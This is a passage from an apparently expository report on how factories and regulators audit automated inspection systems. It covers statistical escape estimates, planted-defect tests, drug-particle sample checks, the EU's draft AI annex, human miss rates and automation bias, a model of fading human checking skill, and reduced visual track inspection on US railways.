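An inverse-probability estimator counts each escape found by the audit as 1/π escapes, where π is the probability that the audit would select that part. If π is one in ten, each escape found counts as ten estimated escapes.

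Suppose people check a tenth of the high scorers and a hundredth of the other passed parts, about 10,900 parts in all. They find five escapes among the high scorers and none among the others, so they estimate 5 × 10 = 50 escapes in total. Scaling up from the whole sample without weighting the two groups would give about 459. But the weighted estimate is unstable, because a single escape among the other parts would have raised it to 150.

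As with the Begg and Greenes correction, every passed part must have some chance of selection. Auditors should report odd parts they notice outside the plan, but must leave them out of the formula.

Prediction-powered inference, the idea behind the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a second model to get more from the same number of checks:

estimated escape rate = average prediction for all passed parts + average of (label − prediction) for audited parts

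For example, suppose a second model predicts 30 escapes among the parts passed in a year. A random audit of 46,000 of those parts finds three escapes. The model had predicted one of them and made no false predictions in the sample. The two it missed represent about 43 over the whole year, so the estimated total is 30 + 43 = 73. Using the second model makes the estimate more precise for defects it detects. For defects it misses, the estimate depends entirely on the audit, and the factory needs as many checks as before.

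### Estimating the chance of another new type

Confirmed defects also give some idea of how many types the factory has yet to see. Suppose audits and returns have produced 40 defects, and six of them are the only examples of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next defect belongs to a new type is

types seen exactly once ÷ defects seen = 6/40 = 15 percent

Six of the 40 defects are the only ones of their type. Each of those six would have been a new type if it had arrived last, so the next defect should be a new type about 15 percent of the time. The estimate is rough, since it would have been 10 percent with four such defects and 20 percent with eight.

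It applies only if the next defect reaches the factory's records in the same way as the first 40. Defects from the reject bin would predict escapes poorly. On the hypothetical line, the new type makes up 0.5 percent of the defective parts in the bin but 69 percent of the escapes.

The estimate also depends on how inspectors record what they find. If they enter every odd mark as "other", the six one-off types become one type with six examples, and the estimate drops to zero.

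### Two inspectors on the same parts

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals, and it can also estimate how many defects two inspectors have both missed. Suppose two people check the same parts separately. The first finds 80 defects, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first inspector found 48 of the second inspector's 60, or 80 percent. If that inspector also found 80 percent of all the defects, there are 100:

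estimated total = (80 × 60) ÷ 48 = 100

Together they found 92 different defects, so about eight remain.

This works only if the second inspector is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first one did. Suppose another 50 parts have a hole in the underside and neither inspector turns the parts over. The counts are the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150. A milder version of this problem is common because some defects are harder than others for everyone to find. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

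Two people who label the same photograph are therefore a poor pair. It would be better if one of them handled the part or used a different instrument.

A factory can also treat the inspection system as one of the two inspectors. If people check a random sample of all parts without knowing the system's decisions and find 60 defects, and the system flagged 48 of them, its estimated recall is 80 percent. This estimate is too high if people and the system tend to miss the same defects, a weakness the compressor test also had.

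### Planted defects

Airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect threats. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are far too rare for airports to measure each screener's detection rate, but with planted ones they can measure it within weeks.

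A factory can do the same with known defects. If it plants 100 scratched parts and the system flags 98, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall on such scratches runs from 93 to 99.8 percent. A random audit would need around 100,000 checks to measure recall for known defects as precisely.

Planting defective parts tests the lamp, the camera and the reject mechanism as well as the software. The factory must be able to recover any planted part that the system passes, so that it does not reach a customer. Adding defects to images is cheaper and leaves nothing to recover, but it tests only the software.

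Makers of injectable drugs have used planted defects for decades. They keep test kits that mix good containers with defective ones, such as vials that are cracked or contain glass particles. *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022) describes a typical kit for qualifying human inspectors as having 300 to 500 containers, 30 to 50 of them defective. By the rule of three, an inspector who catches all 30 defects in a kit could still miss nearly 10 percent of similar ones. Running the same kit ten times gives a better measurement of how reliably the inspector catches those 30 defects, but little more information about other defects.

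Manufacturers also use kits to compare machines with people, commonly by the Knapp method, which Julius Knapp and a co-author published in 1980. People inspect each container many times, and its rejection probability is the share of inspections in which they reject it. Containers that people reject at least 70 percent of the time form the "reject zone", and the machine's average rejection rate in this zone must be at least as high as the people's average. The numbers below are invented.

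| Container | Rejections by people, out of 10 | Rejections by machine, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Large glass chip | 10 | 10 |
| Dark fibre | 7 | 10 |
| Pale fibre | 7 | 4 |
| Very small particle | 3 | 0 |

The first three containers are in the reject zone. People and the machine both average 80 percent there, so the machine passes, even though it misses the pale fibre more often than people do. Its failure to find the very small particle does not count. In the industry guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend comparing whole categories of defect and consider it unnecessary to compare individual containers. A broad category such as "fibres" could therefore hide poor detection of pale ones.

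After a machine goes into service, the guide recommends running a functional test kit before and after every batch. The kit can be shortened to obvious defects, such as big particles and cracked or empty containers. A shortened kit would reveal a failed camera but might not reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity to small particles.

Planted defects measure detection only for the types that somebody thought to plant. Unfamiliar defects made by someone outside the engineering team would be more informative than another hundred scratches, but even that person might not think of the stain. Posset and colleagues recommend adding every newly identified defect to the qualification kit. The kit can then show whether a correction works, but some other method has to find the defect first.

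### Functional tests, returns and warranty claims

Functional tests after inspection often cover every item, and the results arrive quickly. If an electrical test rejects a circuit board that the camera passed, the factory gets a labeled example of a missed defect at little extra cost.

Customers can find defects that no factory test looks for, but they take longer. Suppose one in five customers who receive a part with the new defect returns it, always six months after production. The line ships 45 such parts a year, so nine of them will eventually come back. On average, the first of those nine leaves the factory about 41 days after the problem begins, so it comes back more than seven months into the problem. By then, about 27 defective parts have shipped. An audit of 126 parts a day would do only slightly better, finding the problem in nearly six months, after 22 defective parts had shipped.

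Returns could therefore be a good way to discover a new defect, as long as somebody examines them, but they are much worse for counting how often it occurs. Some customers throw away a cheap product without complaining, a shop may replace it without telling the manufacturer, and warranty claims stop when the warranty ends. Customers may never return a product for a cosmetic flaw, and the first complaint about a dangerous defect may come only after it has injured somebody.

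The delay also makes recent production look better than it is. In the example, the factory would have no returns from parts made in the last six months, even if the defect had become ten times as common. Engineers can allow for this by comparing batches over the same period, such as the first nine months after production, but then they have to wait nine months to assess each batch.

A random audit can help with under-reporting. If an audit estimates 65 escapes for a year and six of them come back, about 9 percent of escapes lead to a return. The factory could use that figure to interpret later returns of the same kinds of defect, but not of a new kind, which customers may be more or less likely to notice.

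### The sample check on injectable drugs

Manufacturers of injectable drugs routinely check items that have already passed inspection. A particle in an injection can cause an infection or block a blood vessel, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021). The guidance describes a process in which trained people, machines or both first inspect every container, and the manufacturer's quality unit then takes a random sample from each batch.

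The United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes quality standards for medicines, describes a common arrangement in which machines inspect every container, and people then check the rejected containers and a sample of those that passed. Posset and colleagues advise against inspecting rejected containers again, except for a separate "grey channel" of unclear cases. For example, a camera cannot tell an air bubble from a particle, so the manufacturer can let those containers stand until any bubbles disappear and then inspect them again. In both arrangements, people see some of the containers that the machine passed.

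USP's *〈790〉 Visible Particulates in Injections* requires manufacturers to inspect all injectable products. It defines a batch as "essentially free" of visible particles if no more than a specified number of units show them under the prescribed inspection. The standard therefore allows some defective units to escape detection. USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, a companion guidance chapter, calls visual inspection "a probabilistic process", in which the chance of detection varies with the particle, the drug and the container.

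The USP 38 version of *790 Visible Particulates in Injections* sets an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 0.65 percent for the sample check. Shabushnig, who chaired USP's expert panel on visual inspection, gave the same figure in 2022. An AQL is the highest average defect rate that is tolerable over a continuing series of batches. Manufacturers look up the sample size and the permitted number of defects in a published standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 or ISO 2859.

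For a batch of 20,000 containers, the usual plan is to check 315 and accept the batch if no more than five contain visible particles. The table shows how often a batch would pass.

| Containers with visible particles | Number in a batch of 20,000 | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65% | 130 | 98% |
| 1% | 200 | 90% |
| 2% | 400 | 40% |
| 3% | 600 | 9% |

The check is good at stopping bad batches but often misses rare failures. At the escape rate of the hypothetical line, a sample of 315 would have only a 2 percent chance of containing an escape. For critical defects, such as a crack that could let in bacteria, the rules normally allow none in the sample. But by the rule of three, a clean sample of 315 is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 1 percent, or 190 containers in the batch.

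The samples are much more informative when combined. Checking 315 containers from each of 146 batches gives a total of about 46,000, the audit size the hypothetical line would need. Posset and colleagues recommend analysing results across batches to detect changes in a machine's performance, and they regard this analysis as continuous evidence that the machine still works. They also suggest that people occasionally inspect about 5,000 containers that the machine has already inspected.

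The USP procedure takes about ten seconds per container, five against a black background and five against a white one. At that pace, 46,000 checks take about 128 hours. Posset and colleagues recommend no more than four hours of inspection per person per day, so one inspector would need at least 32 days a year. Many manufacturers could spare an inspector for that long, though a large or complicated product would take longer to check.

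### What happens after the sample check finds something

A single unfamiliar particle is well within the limit of five, so counting defects would not be enough to catch a new type. Posset and colleagues therefore recommend identifying every particle found in the sample check. If a particle did not come from the production process, the manufacturer should find its origin before doing anything else with the batch. The FDA warns that particles from outside the process may make a batch legally "adulterated" even when the sample meets the limit. It also recommends investigating defective units that contain uncommon types of particles.

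These rules give manufacturers a reason to act on a single strange finding, as they might on an inspector's anomaly report. On the hypothetical line, an auditor who found one stained part could record it as one defect in 46,000 without investigating further, but under a rule like the FDA's, someone would have to find out where the stain came from.

If the sample has more defects than the limit allows, the manufacturer should reinspect the whole batch, then take a second sample under tighter limits. Posset and colleagues warn that a machine that missed certain defects the first time is likely to miss them again. The second inspection may therefore need a different method. The FDA recommends no more than one reinspection for a batch with an unusual number of defects, which prevents a manufacturer from repeating the test until the batch passes.

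Some defects can't be seen from outside the container, such as a particle inside the solid cake of a freeze-dried drug. USP requires manufacturers to open a small sample of such products and inspect the contents. For cloudy liquids, Posset and colleagues describe passing the drug through a filter and examining the filter under a microscope. Such testing destroys the sample, so the sample has to be small, but the testing can find particles that cameras and inspectors would miss.

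Some defects still get past inspection and reach patients. Visible particles accounted for 33 percent of the FDA's recall notices for sterile injectable drugs from 2017 to 2021, according to Shabushnig. In December 2021, for example, Gilead recalled two lots of the antiviral drug remdesivir because of glass particles.

When a complaint arrives about a batch that has already shipped, the USP 38 procedure is to inspect 20 units. If none contains particles, the batch still counts as essentially free of them. This is weak evidence, since a batch in which 10.9 percent of units had particles would pass one time in ten. Posset and colleagues advise against plans that allow no defects, except when the defects are critical, because detection is a matter of chance. They recommend samples based on ISO 2859 instead. The FDA advises manufacturers to also consider the history of the product and the factory.

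### European rules and the draft on AI

Annex 1 of the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice covers sterile drugs. The previous version, as quoted in the PDA Letter, required manufacturers to validate alternatives to visual inspection and check the equipment at intervals. A revised version took effect on 25 August 2023 (Eglovitch, 2022, *Annex 1 implementation strategies*). *Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals* describes an earlier draft of the revision. That draft required automated systems to detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection, and to be tested before start-up and at frequent intervals. The final text keeps these requirements and adds that manufacturers should track the number of defects of each type.

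A separate annex on AI is not yet in force. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspectorates, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year.

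PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure how well its human inspectors perform before replacing them. The test data should include "all common and rare variations", with results for subgroups such as types of defect. Manufacturers should also verify the labels, for instance with several independent experts or laboratory tests. These are good requirements for known defects, but nobody can collect test images of a type of defect that has not yet appeared.

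The draft bars critical uses of models that keep learning during operation, which would rule out unattended retraining on the system's own verdicts. This exclusion may be dropped, since it is part of a broader ban that also covers generative AI and EMA is still considering the consultation results, according to its *Good manufacturing practice* page on a workshop in June and July 2026. The agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how manufacturers should validate them.

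The column in Pharmaceutical Online, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes an error that people missed while reviewing an AI model's output one item at a time. A drug company used the model to rate the risk of production incidents, and its quality team approved each rating. After a few months, a review comparing sites found that the model had never rated an incident at one packaging site as high-risk, though some should have been. The model had learned from a site that made sterile drugs, and it gave low or medium ratings to reports without words such as "sterile". The approvers had seen every rating and found each one plausible, so checking a random sample in the same way might not have revealed the problem.

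The draft would also require manufacturers to monitor a model's performance during operation. It suggests recall as one measure but does not specify where the labels for calculating recall should come from. A maker of injectable drugs already gets some of these labels from the sample check on each batch.

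## How well people detect rare defects, and how the skill fades

A sample check produces reliable labels only if the inspectors notice the defects in the sample. Inspectors miss many defects, and they miss a larger share when defects are rare. Even so, a factory is probably right to keep them, because people and machines tend to miss different defects. But inspectors who stop practising may lose their ability to spot defects.

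### How much inspectors miss

In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, finished a review of inspection studies going back to the 1950s. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises the results. Besides the error rates of 20 to 30 percent mentioned earlier, the review found that inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good items. Inspectors differ widely, and no defect is so obvious that all of them find it.

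Sandia then tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme on 140 precision parts. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See reports that the inspectors caught 85 percent of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80 percent. But they also rejected 35 percent of the good parts, which few factories could afford. Having a second inspector recheck the parts that the first was unsure about was not an effective way to improve accuracy, perhaps because inspectors were often confident when they were wrong.

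*Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973) reports on nine experienced inspectors at IBM who examined integrated circuit chips through a microscope, spending a few seconds on each. About 18 percent of the chips had a visible flaw. The inspectors missed 23 percent of the flawed chips and rejected 2 percent of the good ones. They missed 6 percent of chips with too little clearance at the edge, but 56 percent of those where two features touched or a feature was too narrow. Some of the misses were disagreements about the standard, since leaving out 27 borderline chips reduced the miss rate to 16.5 percent.

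Even when the inspectors slowed to between one-third and two-thirds of their normal speed, they missed about 17 percent of flawed chips. At double speed, they missed 30 percent.

Adding a second inspector may also help less than expected. If two people each missed 23 percent of flawed chips independently, together they would miss only about 5 percent. But all nine inspectors gave the same verdict on 79 percent of the chips, and Schoonard and colleagues concluded that the inspectors' judgements were too similar to treat as independent. For some kinds of flaw, most of the errors came from a small share of the chips.

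### Rare defects

Defects are far rarer in factories than in the IBM test. On the hypothetical line, about one part in 950 is defective, and one passed part in 15,000 is an escape. An auditor who checks 126 passed parts a day would encounter an escape about once every four months.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes other experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern to untrained volunteers,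 so expertise does not seem to prevent the effect.

The usual explanation is that people begin to require more evidence before they report a target, which is like raising the threshold on an anomaly score. They can tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they say "nothing there" more readily. They may also stop searching sooner.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. The participants did 1,420 searches at home for £12, so they may have been more bored than trained inspectors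 would be, though a real audit could be just as monotonous.

Feedback can make the problem better or worse. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, people seem to learn not to expect a target. But in a simulated mammography task, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too willing to report cancer.

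*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Planted defects could serve a similar purpose in a factory, besides measuring how well inspectors do.

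The studies that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in at least 1 percent of images, so they do not show how many defects an auditor would miss when only one item in 15,000 is defective. The miss rate could be higher when defects are that rare, so the audit sizes in the previous section may be too small.

### Defects nobody described

The strongest reason for keeping people is that they might notice an unfamiliar defect. Vision Systems Design's *What's the optimal assembly verification method for tough inspection tasks?* says inspectors can do this, but experimental results are mixed.

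In one study, 88 people searched X-ray images of suitcases for guns, knives and scissors. They learned to find about 90 percent of the targets that kept reappearing. When the researchers inserted slightly different weapons, people missed the new items three times as often as the familiar ones, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision*. That would mean they found about 70 percent of the new items. But the new weapons were of the same kinds as the familiar ones, so this test was easier than finding a kind of defect that nobody has described.

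Experts can also overlook something conspicuous when they are searching for something else. In an experiment published by Drew and co-authors in 2013, most radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla inserted into lung scans. An inspector looking for scratches could miss a stain in the same way.

People can miss flaws they are looking for even when the evidence is clear. A report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes ultrasonic examinations at two power plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades. Examiners missed flaws that were clearly visible when people reviewed the recorded data later, so a better sensor would not necessarily have helped.

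These results weaken the case for relying on inspectors to report new defects, especially inspectors who spend all day checking a fixed list. They do not show that machines would do better. The radiologists were not using a detector that compares each scan with normal ones. Such a detector might have flagged the gorilla easily, but it might also have missed a faint shadow that would worry a radiologist.

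### Call workers and a faulty risk score

People have an advantage when they have information that the machine lacks. Quality Digest points out that inspectors know which material and product variant they are looking at and what later production steps will do to it. They can also touch a part or turn it over. Much of the evidence for this advantage is anecdotal, but a software fault in Pennsylvania provided an unusual test of it.

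De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier contact with welfare services. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the scores the tool should have shown.

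Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those given it by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They apparently found signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

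Two things probably helped the hotline workers. They heard the calls and could look up the original records, so they had information independent of the faulty score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

The study used past decisions and did not assign errors at random. It counts a score as an error if it differs from the one the working tool would have given, but that score could also have been wrong about the child. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, though they would have investigated some of these anyway, since they investigated about 45 percent of cases overall.

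### When people and machines miss different things

An inspector can be worth keeping even if the system is better overall. Suppose an inspector on the hypothetical line checks every part and finds 75 percent of the known defects and 60 percent of the new type. Suppose also that, within each type, the inspector is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the system flags it.

| | Total | Found by system | Found by inspector | Found by either |
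|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known defects | 1,000 | 980 | 750 | 995 |
| New defect type | 50 | 5 | 30 | 32 |
| All defects | 1,050 | 985 | 780 | 1,027 |

The inspector finds 205 fewer defects than the system, but together they leave only 23 undetected, compared with 65 for the system alone. In general,

combined recall = system's recall + (1 − system's recall) × share of the system's escapes that the inspector finds

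The last term determines what the inspector adds. In this example it is 42 out of 65, or 65 percent. It would be zero for an inspector who missed everything the system missed, however many other defects that inspector could find. Factories commonly justify replacing people by comparing overall accuracy, which does not measure this term.

A person checking every part would also reject about 20,000 good parts a year at the IBM inspectors' rate of 2 percent, ten times as many as the system. It may therefore make more sense to use people for random audits. But if auditors find only 60 percent of new-type defects, they would need to make about 110,000 checks, instead of 66,000, for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

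Some evidence suggests that combining people and machines works in practice. A 1983 study of jet-engine bearings, cited by See and colleagues, found that neither unaided people nor full automation inspected effectively. A 1993 study found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any of them alone. Both studies are old, and today's systems are much better.

The calculation above is for a factory that rejects a part if either the person or the system finds a defect. If the person instead sees the system's result and makes the final decision, they may overrule correct flags or accept incorrect passes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with a decision aid often do no better than people without one.

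### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a mistaken flag. The operator at Silverline who checks only the marked regions of a cooker hood risks errors of omission, while an operator at a reject bin who approves every flag is making errors of commission.

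Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on automated aids, and that having to answer for their decisions makes them rely less. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as beginners showed automation bias, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

Hiding the system's verdict until the inspector has decided, as in a blind audit, avoids automation bias, but this is harder at a station where the inspector needs the system's markings to work fast enough. See and colleagues also warn that supervising a machine is more passive than inspecting, so attention is more likely to lapse.

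Hiding the machine's verdict cannot restore an inspector's lost skill. Automation bias and lost skill need different tests and remedies, because automation bias can affect someone who would have found the defect alone, while someone out of practice may miss it even without the machine.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The closest evidence of lost detection skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, and compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share of these in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, called the adenoma detection rate, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

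The drop of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure lost skill. The obvious explanation is that doctors had become used to the AI and searched less well without it. However, Gan and Gan (2026) emphasise in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have made less effort, or something else may have changed at the centres. The detection rate also differs from recall, because it depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how many the doctor misses.

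In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Neither study tested inspectors, but inspection depends heavily on judgement, so it may fade more like the pilots' thinking skills than their manual control.

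### A model of fading skill

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a way to calculate how much checking skill an organisation needs to keep. Their model covers people who work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable.

It measures detection with d-prime (d′), a standard quantity in signal detection theory:

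d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of good items wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. Someone who detects half of all errors while wrongly flagging 5 percent of good items therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. The formula has to include false alarms because a person could detect every error by flagging everything, even if they couldn't tell good items from bad ones.

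The two inspection studies show why this is useful. Sandia's inspectors found 85 percent of the defects, compared with 77 percent for IBM's. But they also rejected many more good parts, so their d′ was only about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for IBM's. The two groups inspected different parts, so the lower d′ doesn't mean Sandia's inspectors were worse.

In the model, evidence from separate sources adds up in units of d′ squared:

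d′² = what an untrained person can see + trained skill + the checker's contribution

Skill is a stock that shrinks without practice. In the simulation, 15 percent of it disappears each period:

next period's skill = 0.85 × current skill + what practice and training add

Practice costs money because people do the work more slowly than the machine. The organisation decides how much practice to pay for by weighing that cost against the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan assume that the organisation bears all of this harm and foresees the loss of skill, so their results do not depend on careless management.

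A better checker nevertheless reduces the incentive to practise. The organisation with the weakest checker maintains a skill of 5.12. At that level, with false alarms held at 5 percent, one more unit of skill raises detection by about 3.4 percentage points with the weakest checker, but by only about 0.04 points with the strongest, because detection is already so high. The extra skill would still be valuable in an outage, but outages are uncommon, and much of the skill may fade before the next one.

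The table shows what happens after each checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, people keep a skill of only 0.48. Adding 0.25 for what an untrained person can see and 16 for the checker, then taking the square root, gives a d′ of about 4.1. Without the checker, d′ drops to about 0.85 and detection falls to 21.5 percent, not much above the 12.6 percent expected of untrained people.

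These numbers come from invented settings, and no organisation has measured its own skill this way. The strongest checker is also the best choice on average. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation using it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. During outages alone, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3 percent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 percent. An organisation that cares only about its average can reasonably let its people's skill fade, as long as errors are no more common during outages. They may be more common in a factory, where a new material could both confuse the inspection system and cause new defects.

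An organisation that pays for only part of the damage has even less reason to maintain skill. With the intermediate checker, detection at the start of an outage falls from 50 to 23 percent when the organisation bears 30 percent of the harm instead of all of it. A manufacturer could be in this position if its customers quietly throw away defective products.

### The reserve needed before help arrives

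The organisation could plan to retrain people when the checker fails, but training takes time. Gan and Gan calculate the extra skill it would need in the meantime. Suppose the required skill is 1, 10 percent fades each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The existing staff must then make four decisions without new help, one immediately and one in each of the next three periods.

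If they start with exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, so only the first decision meets the requirement. To have 1 left after three periods of decay, they must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The reserve is therefore about 37 percent. For example, detecting 90 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms requires a skill of 8.31 in the simulation's units. Staff would need to start at 1.372 times that skill, or 11.4, which corresponds to detecting about 96 percent of errors. Staff who could detect exactly 90 percent on the day of the failure would fall below the standard by the next decision.

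The reserve can be smaller if trainees are about to finish, if checking by hand during the outage restores skill, or if the organisation can stop work and wait. People can also flag more items to catch more defects. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases detection by the strongest checker's staff from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. A factory could do this for a few days if it had somewhere to hold the extra rejected parts.

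The calculation assumes somebody has named the error to detect and knows the checker has stopped working. Neither is true of the new defect on the hypothetical line. Gan and Gan make no claim about such unknown failures, but they suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with independently verified answers, which could reveal a decline nobody had noticed. This testing again requires ground truth from current production.

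In their model, a better checker always reduces the value of human skill if people wrongly flag more than 2.28 percent of good items, but many factories need a much lower rate. At lower rates, a better checker still reduces the value of skill if the checker and an untrained person together detect at least half of the errors. This is true of the known defects on the hypothetical line, where the system finds 98 percent. It may not be true of the new type, where the system finds 10 percent, so a somewhat better system could make human skill more valuable for detecting that type.

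### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require people to keep practising skills that might fade through automation or long quiet periods. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

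Under such rules, somebody needs to check that the right kind of practice takes place. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, a government audit found that the agency would have difficulty determining how often pilots flew manually. Three landings are also weak evidence of whether a pilot can diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

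Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules for checkers. Each would do a minimum amount of work without the machine, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and return under supervision after falling below the minimum. They would base that minimum on how many errors people must be able to detect, not just on hours.

Tests must be large to reveal a gradual decline. With 100 defective and 100 good items, the uncertainty in d′ squared is about 0.8, but staff with the intermediate checker would lose only about 0.37 of d′ squared in one period without practice. A factory would need to combine results from several inspectors or wait longer between tests.

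A random audit can provide much of the required practice, because auditors inspect parts without the system's help. But auditors who encounter one escape every four months get almost no practice at recognising bad parts, so most of the defects they practise on would have to be planted.

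## What happened where human checks were reduced

Since 1971, federal rules have required US railroads to have people inspect most main track by eye, usually twice a week. In December 2025 the regulator began letting railroads halve these inspections if they also run measuring equipment over the track every month. Social media companies in 2020, a Swedish breast-screening programme and the driverless-taxi company Waymo also came to rely less on people. In all four cases, what people learned about the machine's failures depended on who else could find them.

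### A waiver for track inspection

Track inspectors walk the line or ride along it slowly, looking for cracks, worn ties and loose parts. A track geometry measurement system uses lasers, cameras and other sensors on a locomotive or railcar to measure the track's shape under the weight of a train, including the distance between the rails. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement from a federation of transport unions, acknowledges the system detects certain geometry defects better than the human eye can.

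In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) instead allowed one inspection a week in a letter of 5 December. The waiver lasts five years and is open to any railroad that runs the equipment at least monthly over all main track and sidings in the territory it chooses. After the first year, the agency will consider allowing fewer visual inspections.

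In 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approved tests of automated track inspection with fewer visual inspections, but it later turned down requests from BNSF, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern to expand their programmes, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025). *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, reports that an appeals court found the agency's reasons for one refusal "arbitrary and capricious". The tests left many questions unanswered, partly because several railroads never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum.

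A person still looks at all the track under the waiver, so this is a smaller change than a factory makes when its operators check only the reject bin. The main loss is time. If inspections are evenly spaced and an inspector has a chance p of noticing a defect on each visit, the average time until somebody finds it is

average time = days between inspections × (1/p − ½)

| Visual inspections | Days between them | Average days to find a defect, p = 1 | Average days to find a defect, p = 0.5 |
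|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 3.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Once a week | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Twice a month | 15.2 | 7.6 | 22.8 |

An extra five days hardly matters for a wooden tie that rots over several years, but it could matter a lot for a broken rail or for ground that a stream is washing away.

### A trigger that counts only geometry

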